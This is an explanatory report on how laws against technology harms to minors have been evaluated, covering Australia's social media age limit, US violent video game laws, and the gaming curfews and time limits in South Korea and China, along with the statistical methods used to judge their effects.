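# What past technology-harm laws achieved, and what that implies for AI regulation

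## How the effect of a technology law is measured

Governments have passed many laws to protect people, mostly children, from the harms of new technologies, such as violent video games, online abuse, the collection of personal data, pornography and social media. Legislators voted on ex ante evidence, which is what people knew about the harm and the remedy before the law passed. For some of these laws, researchers have since done an ex post evaluation, a study of what the law did after it took effect. These evaluations rarely show plain success or failure. In 2021 China banned online games for minors on weekdays and limited them to one evening hour on weekends and holidays. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) found that minors' gaming and internet use fell sharply, with no detectable improvement in school results and no clear gain in physical health. However, the South China Morning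 Post reported on research that found no meaningful drop in heavy play after the rule.

### The chain from law to outcome

The case for any such law depends on two claims. The harm claim is that a technology causes a certain harm of a certain size, and the effectiveness claim is that the law will reduce that harm. Proving the harm claim does not prove the effectiveness claim, though people often argue as if it did. For the law to work, companies have to comply. Users must not get around the rule (circumvention), for example with a false birthdate or a VPN, which is software that hides a user's location. They also must not move the same activity to another site, service or time (displacement). The targeted behaviour then has to fall, and the harm has to fall with it.

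Unusually, the evaluators of Australia's law on social media accounts wrote this chain down. Since December 2025 the law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe the assumed path, in which the law leads platforms to check ages, the checks reduce teenagers' exposure to social media, and reduced exposure improves their health. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, mapped a similar path for its own evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), and listed the assumptions that must hold, including that children will spend the freed time on things that are good for them.

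A law's effect can shrink at each step between enforcement and outcome. Suppose teenagers spend 120 minutes a day on social media and a law tells platforms to close their accounts. The platforms close half. A third of the teenagers who lose an account open another with a false birthdate. The rest stay off, but spend half of the freed time on similar apps that the law doesn't cover. Total time on all these apps then falls by an average of 120 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 20 minutes a day. If an hour less per day would cut depression by 3%, the law cuts it by 1%. If time on these apps doesn't cause depression, the law doesn't reduce depression, even if platforms close every account and teenagers don't switch to other apps.

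In practice, the first problem is often compliance. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* quotes a commentary on Australia by the health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one." About half of the Australian children who still had accounts three months into the ban said in the eSafety Commissioner's survey that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

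Most studies measure only one or two points on this chain, so their conclusions depend on which points they choose. In the same survey, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell by a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell by only a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%. In Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, Sean Geraghty and Mike Goldstein list five possible measures of success: fewer accounts, fewer hours on social media, less total screen time, more time active outside the home, and better mental health. They settle on total screen time and are disappointed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a leading advocate of such limits, sees immediate progress in the 4.7 million accounts that platforms removed. Both assessments can be right because they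 concern different links in the chain. Similarly, China's main games industry association declared youth gaming addiction "basically resolved", although The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) reported that teenagers were not studying more.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The Australian figures come from a before-and-after survey of 803 children, so some of the change might have happened without the law. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), and evaluating a law mostly means estimating this well.

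Before-and-after comparisons mislead when the outcome was already rising or falling before the law. Suppose police record 100 cases of an online offence in one year, 90 the next and 80 the year after. A law then takes effect, and they record 70. Cases were already falling by ten a year, so the best guess without the law is also 70 and the estimated effect is zero, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute the drop of ten to the law. The comparison can also miss a real effect. If cases had been rising by ten a year and stopped rising when the law took effect, it would show no change, though the law may have prevented ten cases.

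Difference-in-differences deals with this by adding a comparison group. It is, in the words of Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design", meaning a design that imitates an experiment where researchers cannot run one. Say that online bullying affects 20% of teenagers in State A before its law and 16% after. In State B, which has no law, the figure goes from 18% to 17%. State A improved by 4 points and State B by 1, so the estimate is

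(16 − 20) − (17 − 18) = −3 points.

This estimate is right only if outcomes in the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers usually check whether the gap between the states held steady in earlier years, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove that it holds in later years. The law also must not have affected the comparison group, even indirectly. Wang found that 18-year-olds in Chinese boarding schools, who were not subject to the gaming limit, also cut back on daily gaming, presumably because their younger schoolmates had. Using them as the comparison group makes the estimated effect too small.

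A law's effect is also harder to measure when places adopt the law at different times, as US states usually do. For years the standard approach was a single regression covering all the states and years, with an adjustment for each state and each year and one number for the law's effect. In a simple example, two states each have 100 cases of some harm a year and would stay at that level without the law. The law cuts harm by 2 cases in its first year and by 10 in its second, as more companies comply.

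| Cases per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (law from year 2) | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Late state (law from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The regression averages two comparisons. The first compares the early state's change from year 1 to year 2 with that of the late state, which has no law yet, and correctly gives −2 − 0 = −2. The second compares the late state's change from year 2 to year 3 with that of the early state, which already has the law, and gives −2 − (−8) = +6. The average is +2, so the regression shows harm going up by 2, although the law reduced harm in every state and every year that it was in force. Econometricians call the second step a "forbidden comparison". *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) traces the wrong sign to this step, which treats the early state's still-growing reduction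 in harm as the normal trend. Laws whose effects build slowly are the most prone to this error because the regression gives long-term effects too little weight or even negative weight, as *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) explains in an analysis of overdose deaths.

Newer estimators compare adopting states only with states that do not yet have the law. If a third state never adopts the law and stays at 100, these estimators recover the three true effects of −2, −10 and −2, which average about −4.7.

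Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers with the newer estimators. The estimate changed sign in 12.0 to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the estimator. Much of that was noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at only 0.7 to 2.4%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, did the same for business journals and found sign changes in 18.0 to 25.1% of comparisons. They were more common where no untreated group remained at the end, as happens with any law that every state eventually passes. Older studies of staggered laws are therefore worth rechecking, but this problem alone is not a reason to reject them.

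When no single place makes a fair comparison, synthetic control builds one from a weighted mix of places without the law. Suppose State A's residents make 50 visits per head to some type of website in one year and 48 the next. The figures are 40 and 40 in State B, and 65 and 60 in State C. Neither state matches State A, but a mix of 60% B and 40% C gives exactly 50 and 48. After State A passes its law, B has 39 visits per head and C has 54, so the mix has 45. State A has 41, so the estimated effect of the law is 4 fewer visits per head.

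Synthetic control estimates can depend on choices that seem minor. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) showed this in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, using simulated data modelled on Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from its mineral wealth. Two popular statistics packages set the weights differently by default. Changing which category is left out of a variable such as age group also moved the weight on an unrelated variable from about 25% to 46% in their worked example. A close match before the law does not settle which version to believe, so a single synthetic control estimate reported without alternatives is weaker evidence than it appears.

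Regression discontinuity estimates a law's effect by comparing people just on either side of a cutoff in the law. Suppose a law bars under-16s from an app. The share of teenagers who use the app daily rises by one percentage point with each month of age and reaches 70% just before the sixteenth birthday. Just after the birthday it is 78%, and it continues to rise at the same pace. The jump of 8 points is the estimated effect of the restriction. Comparing all 15-year-olds (64% on average) with all 16-year-olds (84%) would give a difference of 20 points, 12 of which come from the rise in use with age.

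The design is credible when nothing else changes at the cutoff, but Barnes and colleagues note that in Australia 16 is also the age of consent in most states, the age for a learner's driving licence and a point at which pupils can leave school. The estimate also holds only for people near the cutoff. It cannot show how the law affects a nine-year-old who has never had an account, and Barnes and colleagues think that children who have yet to start may gain the most.

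### Small samples and unreliable answers

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a law cuts the share of teenagers who are bullied from 20% to 18%. A survey of 200 teenagers in each group that found this 2-point fall would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. Such a survey would detect the effect less than one time in ten. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 6,000 teenagers in each group. Effects shrink along the chain from law to outcome, so the outcomes people care about most are the hardest to measure.

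The Australian study was too small to give a precise estimate. Barnes and colleagues recruited 436 teenagers and planned their sample to detect a jump of 45 percentage points in daily use, which would be a very large effect. The main analysis included only the teenagers closest to the cutoff, 49 below it and 38 above. The estimated gap in daily use was 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that the data do not rule out) from −92 to +83 points. The study therefore could not rule out a large effect in either direction, and the researchers say that it was underpowered. Yet in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward took it, along with other Australian studies, to show that "a simple ban is ineffective". The paper's better evidence for that view is that at least 86% of the under-16s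 were still using restricted platforms.

Much of this research also relies on asking people what they do online. Wang cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of about 0.38 between self-reported and logged digital use, so self-reports explain only about a seventh of the variation in actual use. Random errors mostly make the estimate less precise, but the estimate can be biased if the law itself changes how people answer. Suppose 80% of teenagers use a platform before a ban and all of them admit it. If 80% still use it afterwards but one in ten of those users denies it, reported use falls to 72%, and the survey shows an 8-point drop that never happened. María del Mar Sánchez Vera, commenting on another Australian study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*, warned of this bias towards socially acceptable answers. Phone logs and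 platform records are better where researchers can get them. Barnes and colleagues collected phone screenshots from some of their teenagers, and these agreed with the survey answers.

### No effect, side harm and backfire

A law had no effect if the harm it targeted ended up about where it would have been without the law. A study can support that conclusion only if its confidence interval is narrow and close to zero. A law backfired if the targeted harm ended up worse than it would have been without the law, though critics tend to use "failed" and "backfired" interchangeably. A side harm is a new harm other than the one the law targets.

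A law can reduce what it targets and still cause a side harm, which a study that tracks only the target will miss. In Australia, the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The eSafety Commissioner treats this as a potential unintended consequence, but without a comparison group the data can't show whether the law caused the rise. Laws can also displace children to other platforms. A law against online bullying backfires if children leave a moderated platform for one with more bullying, and it causes a side harm if they encounter gambling there. Purba and colleagues, in a journal analysis summarised by BMJ Group, expect some displacement, for instance to encrypted messaging and AI chat systems, and want evaluators to measure much more than screen time.

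The most serious claim about a law is that it increased the harm it was meant to reduce, and this claim takes the most care to establish. A law that makes schools or police record more incidents will raise the recorded number even if the true number falls.

### The choice of cases

The eight cases below range from US campaigns against selling violent games to minors to Australia's account limit. Each involves a law, or a legislative campaign, against a harm attributed to a technology, and each has later measurements of the harm, the law's effects or both. They are not a random sample of technology laws. Researchers tend to study controversial laws with a clear start date and usable data, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than an unremarkable success. Many dull rules that work, or that do nothing, have probably never been evaluated. The share of these eight that disappointed is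 therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all technology laws that do.

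## US laws against selling violent video games to minors

In the early 2000s, several US cities, counties and states tried to stop shops and arcades from supplying violent video games to minors. Courts blocked these laws before anyone could measure their effects, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. However, judges examined in unusual detail the claim that the games harm minors, and researchers have kept testing it since.

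### The laws

California passed the best-known law in October 2005. It barred shops from selling or renting "violent video games" to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and had no serious value for minors. Parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could still buy these games for a child. Judge Ronald Whyte suspended the law before it took effect and blocked it permanently in *Video Software Dealers Association et al v. Schwarzenegger et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2007), where he also reviewed the earlier attempts.

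| Place | Restriction | Year a court blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | Minors needed a parent with them to play graphically violent games | 2001 |
| St. Louis County | No sale or rental of graphically violent games to minors | 2003 |
| Washington State | No games with violence against police officers for minors | 2004 |
| Illinois | Criminal penalties for selling or renting certain violent games to minors | 2005 |
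| Michigan | No "ultra-violent explicit" games for minors | 2006 |
| Minnesota | Fines for under-17s who rented or bought games rated for older players | 2006 |
| Louisiana | Criminal penalties for supplying games that appealed to minors' morbid interest in violence | 2006 |

None of these laws limited how long minors could play, as South Korea and China later did.

Supporters feared real violence, and an earlier California bill, *AB 1792* (2004), contained a finding that serious violent incidents by minors had increased since violent games appeared, though juvenile arrests for violent crime had been falling for about a decade after peaking in 1994. The 2005 law's sponsor, the legislator and child psychologist Leland Yee, said in Psychiatric News' *Psychiatric Input Contributes To Law Restricting Video Games* that it gained support after the discovery of hidden sex scenes in the game *Grand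 Theft Auto: San Andreas*. Doug Lowenstein, head of the games industry's trade association, predicted in GameSpot's *Schwarzenegger signs game-restriction bill* that courts would strike the law down, as they had struck down similar ones.

### The evidence at the time

Most of the research behind these laws concerned aggression, which psychologists define as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm, from a shove to a murder. Experimenters cannot let volunteers assault each other, so they use mild substitutes. Typically, volunteers play a violent or non-violent game for a few minutes, then compete against an opponent whom they can punish with a blast of noise. Experimenters count louder or longer blasts as more aggressive. Other experiments measure aggressive thoughts. In one test, children filled in the missing letter in "explo_e", and "explode" counted as more aggressive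 than "explore".

In *Video games and aggressive thoughts, feelings, and behavior*, Anderson and Dill (2000) found through surveys that people who played more violent games in daily life reported more aggressive behaviour and delinquency. In laboratory experiments, playing a graphically violent game increased aggressive thoughts and behaviour.

By 2001 researchers had run 33 independent tests of the link between violent games and aggressive behaviour, with 3,033 participants. The average correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that violent play was associated with less than 4% of the variation in aggression. The correlation was nearly the same in experiments (0.18) as in other studies (0.19), which supporters took as a sign that the effect was real. But the experiments measured only the minutes after play, and the surveys could not rule out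 that aggressive children simply prefer violent games. *The Effects of Violent Video Games on Aggression* (Sherry, 2001) pooled much of the same research and found a smaller effect than earlier researchers had found for television violence.

### How the courts weighed it

When California defended its law on appeal, it stopped arguing that the law would prevent violence against others. Under the First Amendment, the government can suppress speech to prevent violence only if the speech is intended and likely to incite imminent lawless action, and video games do not meet that test. The state therefore argued that the law would protect the children who play the games from psychological or neurological harm.

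In *Video Software Dealers Association v. Schwarzenegger* (2009), the Ninth Circuit found that California's own evidence came with warnings against the conclusions the state drew from it. California relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson, who had written in a 2004 review that there were too few studies to test whether children were more susceptible than adults to the effects of violent games. Anderson also called the lack of studies that follow the same players over time a "glaring empirical gap". Douglas Gentile and colleagues had found that eighth and ninth graders who played more violent games got into more fights, but they cautioned against inferring which caused which. The state cited a two-page press release as evidence that violent games alter brain activity.

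The case ended in 2011, when the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, applied strict scrutiny, which allows a state to restrict speech because of its content only if the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. He wrote that California "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He read the studies as showing at best a correlation between violent games and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. Anderson had testified in another case that violent games had about the same effect as violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons or saw a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, which made Scalia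 doubt that the state was pursuing the interest it claimed.

Justice Stephen Breyer also applied strict scrutiny, though less mechanically, and would have upheld the law. He cited newer studies that followed children over time and found that those who played more violent games became more aggressive. These studies partly filled the gap that Anderson had described. Breyer also cited a 2010 review by Anderson and colleagues, which described violent games as a causal risk factor for long-term harm. He argued that games teach more effectively than films because players practise violent acts and earn rewards for them. With help from the Court's library, he compiled two lists of journal articles, one supporting the harm claim and one not.

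Breyer admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which side was right, and relied on medical associations that had reviewed the research and on the judgement of the elected legislature. Scalia took this admission to mean that California had not proved its case. Breyer required less proof, partly because the law restricted so little, since parents could still buy any game for their children. The disagreement was therefore as much about which side should lose when the evidence is uncertain as about the studies themselves. Breyer's lists don't settle the scientific question, because counting published articles ignores their quality and leaves out unpublished null results.

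Justice Samuel Alito voted to strike down the law because its definition of a violent game was too vague, but he thought the majority was too confident that games were like older media. He warned that the majority might be demanding evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable".

### What happened in shops without the law

The industry already had a voluntary rating system, in which "M" marks games for players aged 17 and over. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tested it by sending children into shops without an adult. In 2004, 69% of the 13- to 16-year-olds could buy an M-rated game. By 2009, about 20% of the under-17s could.

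Scalia concluded that the law would close only a modest gap, and noted that some 18% of retailers still sold alcohol to under-age buyers, although this had long been illegal. But the fall from 69% to 20% does not show what the industry would have done if left alone, since it had adopted the ratings under the threat of federal regulation, as Alito pointed out. Alito and Breyer warned that shops might enforce the ratings less strictly once the Court removed that threat. That had not happened by the FTC's next published check, in 2013, when 13% of the children could buy an M-rated game. These checks cover only shops, and many players now download their games.

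### Later tests of the harm claim

Later researchers tried to fix the flaws that critics had found in the early work. One flaw was that experimenters often compared very different games, so a difference in aggression might come from difficulty or frustration as well as violence. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues controlled for this and concluded that the effect of 15 minutes of violent play may be "small and indistinguishable from zero", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*.

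Another flaw was that researchers could choose among many measures of aggression after seeing the data, which usually let them find one that gave a positive result. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, therefore fixed their analysis plan and had reviewers approve it before collecting any data. They asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds what they had been playing, took the violence of each game from official age ratings, and had a parent or other carer report the teenager's aggressive behaviour over the past month. They found no relationship between violent play and aggression, either steady or only above a certain amount of play. In Science News Explores' *Teens who play violent video games aren't any more violent*, Przybylski called the evidence that games make young people aggressive "very low quality".

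A sample of this size would detect a correlation of 0.09 about four times in five. The result is strong evidence against an effect as large as 0.19, but the study could easily have missed one of 0.05. Carers also do not see everything teenagers do. Przybylski and Weinstein found at least three correlations between gaming and aggression in measures outside their plan, so a less disciplined study could have reported a positive result.

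Two meta-analyses of studies that follow children over time found similarly small links between violent game play and later aggression, but interpreted them differently. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time*, combined 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants. Violent play predicted later physical aggression even after adjusting for the children's initial aggression. The standardised effect, which is on a similar scale to a correlation, was about 0.11, or 0.08 with further adjustments. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of about 0.06. They argue that errors in measurement and study design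 can easily produce a correlation below 0.10, and note that the better studies found smaller effects. Prescott and colleagues consider the effect small but real because it persists after the adjustments.

### Violent crime

Sceptics often point out that youth violence fell from the mid-1990s while game sales rose. This is weak evidence by itself because many other things changed at the same time, which also weakened the claim in *AB 1792*. Suppose that arrests would have fallen from 500 to 250 per 100,000 teenagers for reasons unrelated to games, and that violent games raised the later figure by 5%, to about 263. Arrests would still have fallen by nearly half while sales rose. The trend does rule out a very large effect, unless something else was reducing violence even faster.

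Studies of sales and crime over shorter periods are more informative. *Violent video games and real-world violence* (Markey, Markey and French, 2015) compared US rates of serious assault and homicide with game sales and with online searches for guides to violent games. Violence did not increase when interest in the games rose, and it sometimes fell. *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2016) used weekly sales and also found no increase in violent crime. This may be because people playing at home are not out committing crimes, which could offset any increase in aggression. These studies cannot detect an effect that takes years to build up.

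Suziedelyte (2021), in *Is it only a game?*, compared children's behaviour before and after the release of new violent games. Violence against other people did not increase, but parents reported that children were more likely to destroy things. These results are consistent with a small effect on minor aggression and none on violent crime.

The American Psychological Association made the same distinction in a 2020 resolution. It reported a small, reliable association between violent games and aggressive behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but found too little evidence that the games cause violence, and called it scientifically unsound to blame them for it. Politicians had continued to blame them. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, Donald Trump said he was hearing that violent games were "really shaping young people's thoughts", as The Week reported in *Do violent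 video games make teenagers more aggressive?*.

Some researchers reply that small effects can matter when millions of people play. Huesmann (2007), in *The Impact of Electronic Media Violence*, argued that violent media raise the risk of violent behaviour, and compared the size of the effect with those of other well-known threats to society. Suppose, for example, that aggressiveness follows a bell curve and that only people more than three standard deviations above the average, about 14 in 10,000, commit serious violence. If games raised everyone's aggressiveness by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice in any individual, the number would rise to about 19, an increase of more than a third.

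The calculation works only if pushing, noise blasts and serious assault lie on the same scale, and if games affect the most aggressive people as much as everyone else. The evidence for this is poor. *Researchers Suspect "Perfect Storm" of Political Opportunism in Game Violence Studies*, an article in Pure Nintendo, reports an analysis that pooled studies of media violence and found weaker effects as measures came closer to actual violence. If that pattern holds, reliable laboratory results are weak evidence about crime. California's legislators needed separate evidence that the extra aggression leads to assaults, and neither the state's studies nor Breyer's lists provided it.

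## Limits on children's gaming time in South Korea and China

The American laws regulated the content of games, and courts blocked them before they took effect. South Korea and China instead limited when and how long minors could play online, regardless of the game. These limits were in force for years, so researchers could measure their effects.

### South Korea's midnight curfew

In April 2011 South Korea's National Assembly barred companies from offering online games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban, which Koreans called the shutdown law or the Cinderella law, took effect that November. It aimed to prevent game addiction and make sure that young people got enough sleep (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015, *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection*).

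The culture ministry had announced a curfew a year earlier, hoping to eradicate addiction among teenagers, according to eSchool News' *Korea bans minors from online games after midnight* (2010). It also wanted to slow the connections of minors who stayed logged in too long. The Ministry of Gender Equality and Family, which is responsible for youth policy, then took the lead on the law. Global Voices reported that this ministry widened the law's scope even though many critics doubted that it was legitimate or would work.

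Legislators had little evidence of harm, and experts did not agree on what game addiction was. The American Psychiatric Association first listed "internet gaming disorder" in 2013, and then only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization did not add gaming disorder to its classification of diseases until 2019. Estimates of how common it is still depend heavily on the definition. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, cite one estimate of 4.6% of adolescents and another, from China, of 17%.

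South Korean legislators had some evidence that a gaming curfew might not work. In 2003, Thailand asked game companies to shut out minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Kim and colleagues report that the companies struggled to verify who was playing and that teenagers easily used other people's identification. Thailand's curfew was only a recommendation, whereas South Korea's was binding, so the Thai failure did not prove that the Korean law would fail, but Korean teenagers could also use other people's identification.

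The games industry and a civic group, Cultural Action, each challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. The court considered whether the law violated teenagers' freedom to play, companies' freedom to do business and parents' right to bring up their children, and upheld it in 2014.

### What the curfew changed

Two studies evaluated the law using the same national online survey, which asks a new sample of middle and high school students about their health and habits every year. *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight* (Lee, Kim and Hong, 2017) used the answers of 13- to 18-year-olds from 2011 and 2012. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used the survey through 2015 and ran a difference-in-differences comparison between about 142,000 students aged 15 or under, whom the curfew covered, and about 102,000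 aged 16 or over, whom it did not.

| Outcome | Lee and colleagues, 2011–2012 | Choi and colleagues, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use | 1.6 points more likely to be in a high-use group | 3.6 minutes a day less in 2012 and 3.2 less in 2013, then no detectable difference |
| Internet addiction | 0.7 points less likely | No change |
| Sleep | 1.5 minutes more | No change |

The survey covered so many students that even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The 3.6-minute estimate has a margin of error of about two minutes either way, so the survey rules out a large average effect. By 2015 the younger students were using the internet 2.2 minutes a day more than the comparison predicted, a difference that could be due to chance.

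A small average change can result from a large effect on a few people. Suppose 5% of under-16s played for an hour after midnight and the law stopped all of them. Average internet use would fall by 3 minutes a day, close to what Choi and colleagues found for 2012. But the law was meant for these late-night players, and if it had helped many of them, addiction should have fallen noticeably too. Lee and colleagues found a drop of less than one percentage point, and Choi and colleagues found no drop.

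Starting school later did more for sleep than the gaming curfew. Yang and Choi (2019) found in *The effect of delaying school start time on adolescents' time use* that after South Korea moved the start of the school day to 9 a.m., secondary school students slept 16 minutes more each weekday and 8 minutes less each weekend day. That adds up to about an hour more sleep a week, compared with about ten minutes from the curfew in the more favourable of the two studies. The comparison is a little unfair, since a later start affects every student and the curfew affected only those who would have been playing.

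*Protecting Consumers from Themselves* uses records of individual players' time and spending, which can show who cut back in a way that surveys of all students cannot. It combines difference-in-differences, a regression discontinuity, and matching of restricted players with similar unrestricted ones. Play fell overall and among average players, but heavy players cut back less and the heaviest played more. Spending hardly changed. These results could explain why Lee and colleagues found students more likely to be in a high-use group, even though Choi and colleagues found that average use dipped in 2012. If the play records are right, the law mostly restrained players who were at little risk of addiction.

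In January 2012 South Korea added a second scheme, which let parents ask a game company to restrict the hours of a child under 18. *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown* tested both schemes and found that neither changed how long young people played.

### Workarounds, phones and repeal

Young players soon found ways round the curfew, such as using a parent's account. About a month after the curfew began, TechSpot reported that a panel commissioned by a Korean games site had found only a "nominal" impact on young players.

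The government wrote the law for online games played on computers and did not enforce it on smartphones, which were spreading quickly among teenagers. Officials considered extending the curfew to mobile games but never did, according to Sang, Park and Seo's *Mobile Game Regulation in South Korea*. The law therefore covered a shrinking share of play. This may be why the small reduction that Choi and colleagues found in 2012 had disappeared by 2014, although their survey measured internet use as a whole and cannot isolate phone games.

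In 2018 Kim Byung-kwan, a legislator in the governing party, called the law unfair and proposed scrapping it (Yoon, 2018, *Lawmaker urges scrap of 'forced game shutdown law'*). The proposal made no progress until 2021, when teenagers discovered that they could not buy *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children. Microsoft, which owns the game, had limited its Korean accounts to adults instead of building a separate midnight cutoff. As a side harm, a law against playing at night had shut children out of a harmless game all day.

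The teenagers petitioned the president's office, and the government announced that it would give children and parents more choice by abolishing the law. The National Assembly voted for repeal in November 2021, and the curfew ended on 1 January 2022. The parental-choice scheme is now the only legal limit on minors' playing time, according to Ungovr's *South Korea*. The Korea Economic Institute's *Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction* attributes the repeal to appeals to individual choice, which it considers more persuasive than the industry's complaints about lost business. The disappointing evaluations had been published years before the repeal.

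### China's two rules

China also feared addiction and defined it loosely. Kim and colleagues cite a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences survey that counted people as internet addicts if they spent more than 90 minutes a day online outside working hours. By that standard, 14% of internet users under 29 were addicts.

In November 2019 the Chinese government limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Players had to register under their real names with an identity document. The limit was not very demanding, since official figures cited by Wang show that only 24% of minors played mobile games for more than 90 minutes on weekdays.

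The second rule, which took effect on 1 September 2021, was much stricter. Minors could play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. Companies had to check identities against a national database and log minors out automatically when their hour ended. Those that failed to do so could face fines or lose their licences. The rule covered online games on phones, computers and consoles, but not offline games.

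Identity checks show who owns an account, but not always who is playing. Fortune (2021) reported on a player who wiped out an opposing team at 3 a.m. on a Monday, using an account registered to a 60-year-old. Social media users suspected the player was a child. The account had passed 17 facial recognition checks that year, and the game's owner, Tencent, could not establish who had been playing.

### Seven billion hours of play

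The best-known evaluation of these rules, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), mainly concerns the weaker one, from 2019. It uses play records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. The records cover 7 billion hours of play in China, from 2.4 billion player profiles and more than a million games, in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the rule began. The software logged play automatically, so the study did not rely on players to remember or admit how long they had played.

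Zendle and colleagues counted a week of play as heavy if the profile was active for more than four hours a day on six days. The share of profiles that played heavily in an average week rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% afterwards. Average play also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.

With billions of records, almost any difference is statistically significant. Zendle and colleagues had therefore preregistered a threshold, publicly, before analysing the data. They would treat a change as meaningful only if the odds of heavy play changed by a factor of 2.0. The odds rose by a factor of 1.14, so the researchers did not conclude that the rule had backfired. Heavy play rose by more than this over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries that had not introduced such a rule. The researchers found no significant difference between China and other East Asian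 places.

The data did not include ages, however, so the researchers could not separate minors from adults. Tencent has reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of the heavy players in the Unity data and all of them stopped playing heavily, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%, a factor of 1.07. That is smaller than the ordinary swings in countries without a rule and far below 2.0. The share of minors may have been higher before the 2019 rule, but even at 20% the factor would have been only 1.25. The study could therefore have found no effect even if every Chinese minor had complied.

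Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults could have masked a fall in heavy play among minors, but think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because they show only that heavy play did not fall overall in the part of the market they measured, which consists mostly of mobile games by small developers. These developers may have been slow to check ages. If so, some minors may have moved to their games from those of large companies like Tencent, which would have raised heavy play in the Unity data even if minors were playing less overall.

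Another problem is that there were more profiles than people in China, so many players must have had several. Someone who spread six hours a day across three profiles might not count as a heavy player.

At reviewers' request, the team repeated the analysis around the start of the 2021 rule and found that heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles. The data again mixed adults with minors, so this result provides little evidence of whether the stricter rule worked.

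### Surveys of minors after 2021

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed pupils in December 2021, three months after the stricter rule began. They selected 430 who said they had played online games for at least two hours a day before the rule. Of these, 14% said they now used a family member's identity when a game locked them out, and 3% said they rented someone else's account. The researchers counted the 84.7% who reported neither as compliant.

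This definition is generous because the list of answers had no option for using a VPN or a foreign app store, so pupils who used either would have counted as compliant. Also, 24% of these heavy players said they did not feel restricted, which is strange because they had averaged three and a half hours a day and could now legally play only three hours a week.

Xiao (2025), who had worked on the Unity study, objected in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time* that Zhou and colleagues had ignored the 2019 rule. Minors who played for two hours a day were already breaking that rule, so the sample consisted of children who already got around limits and was a poor guide to minors in general.

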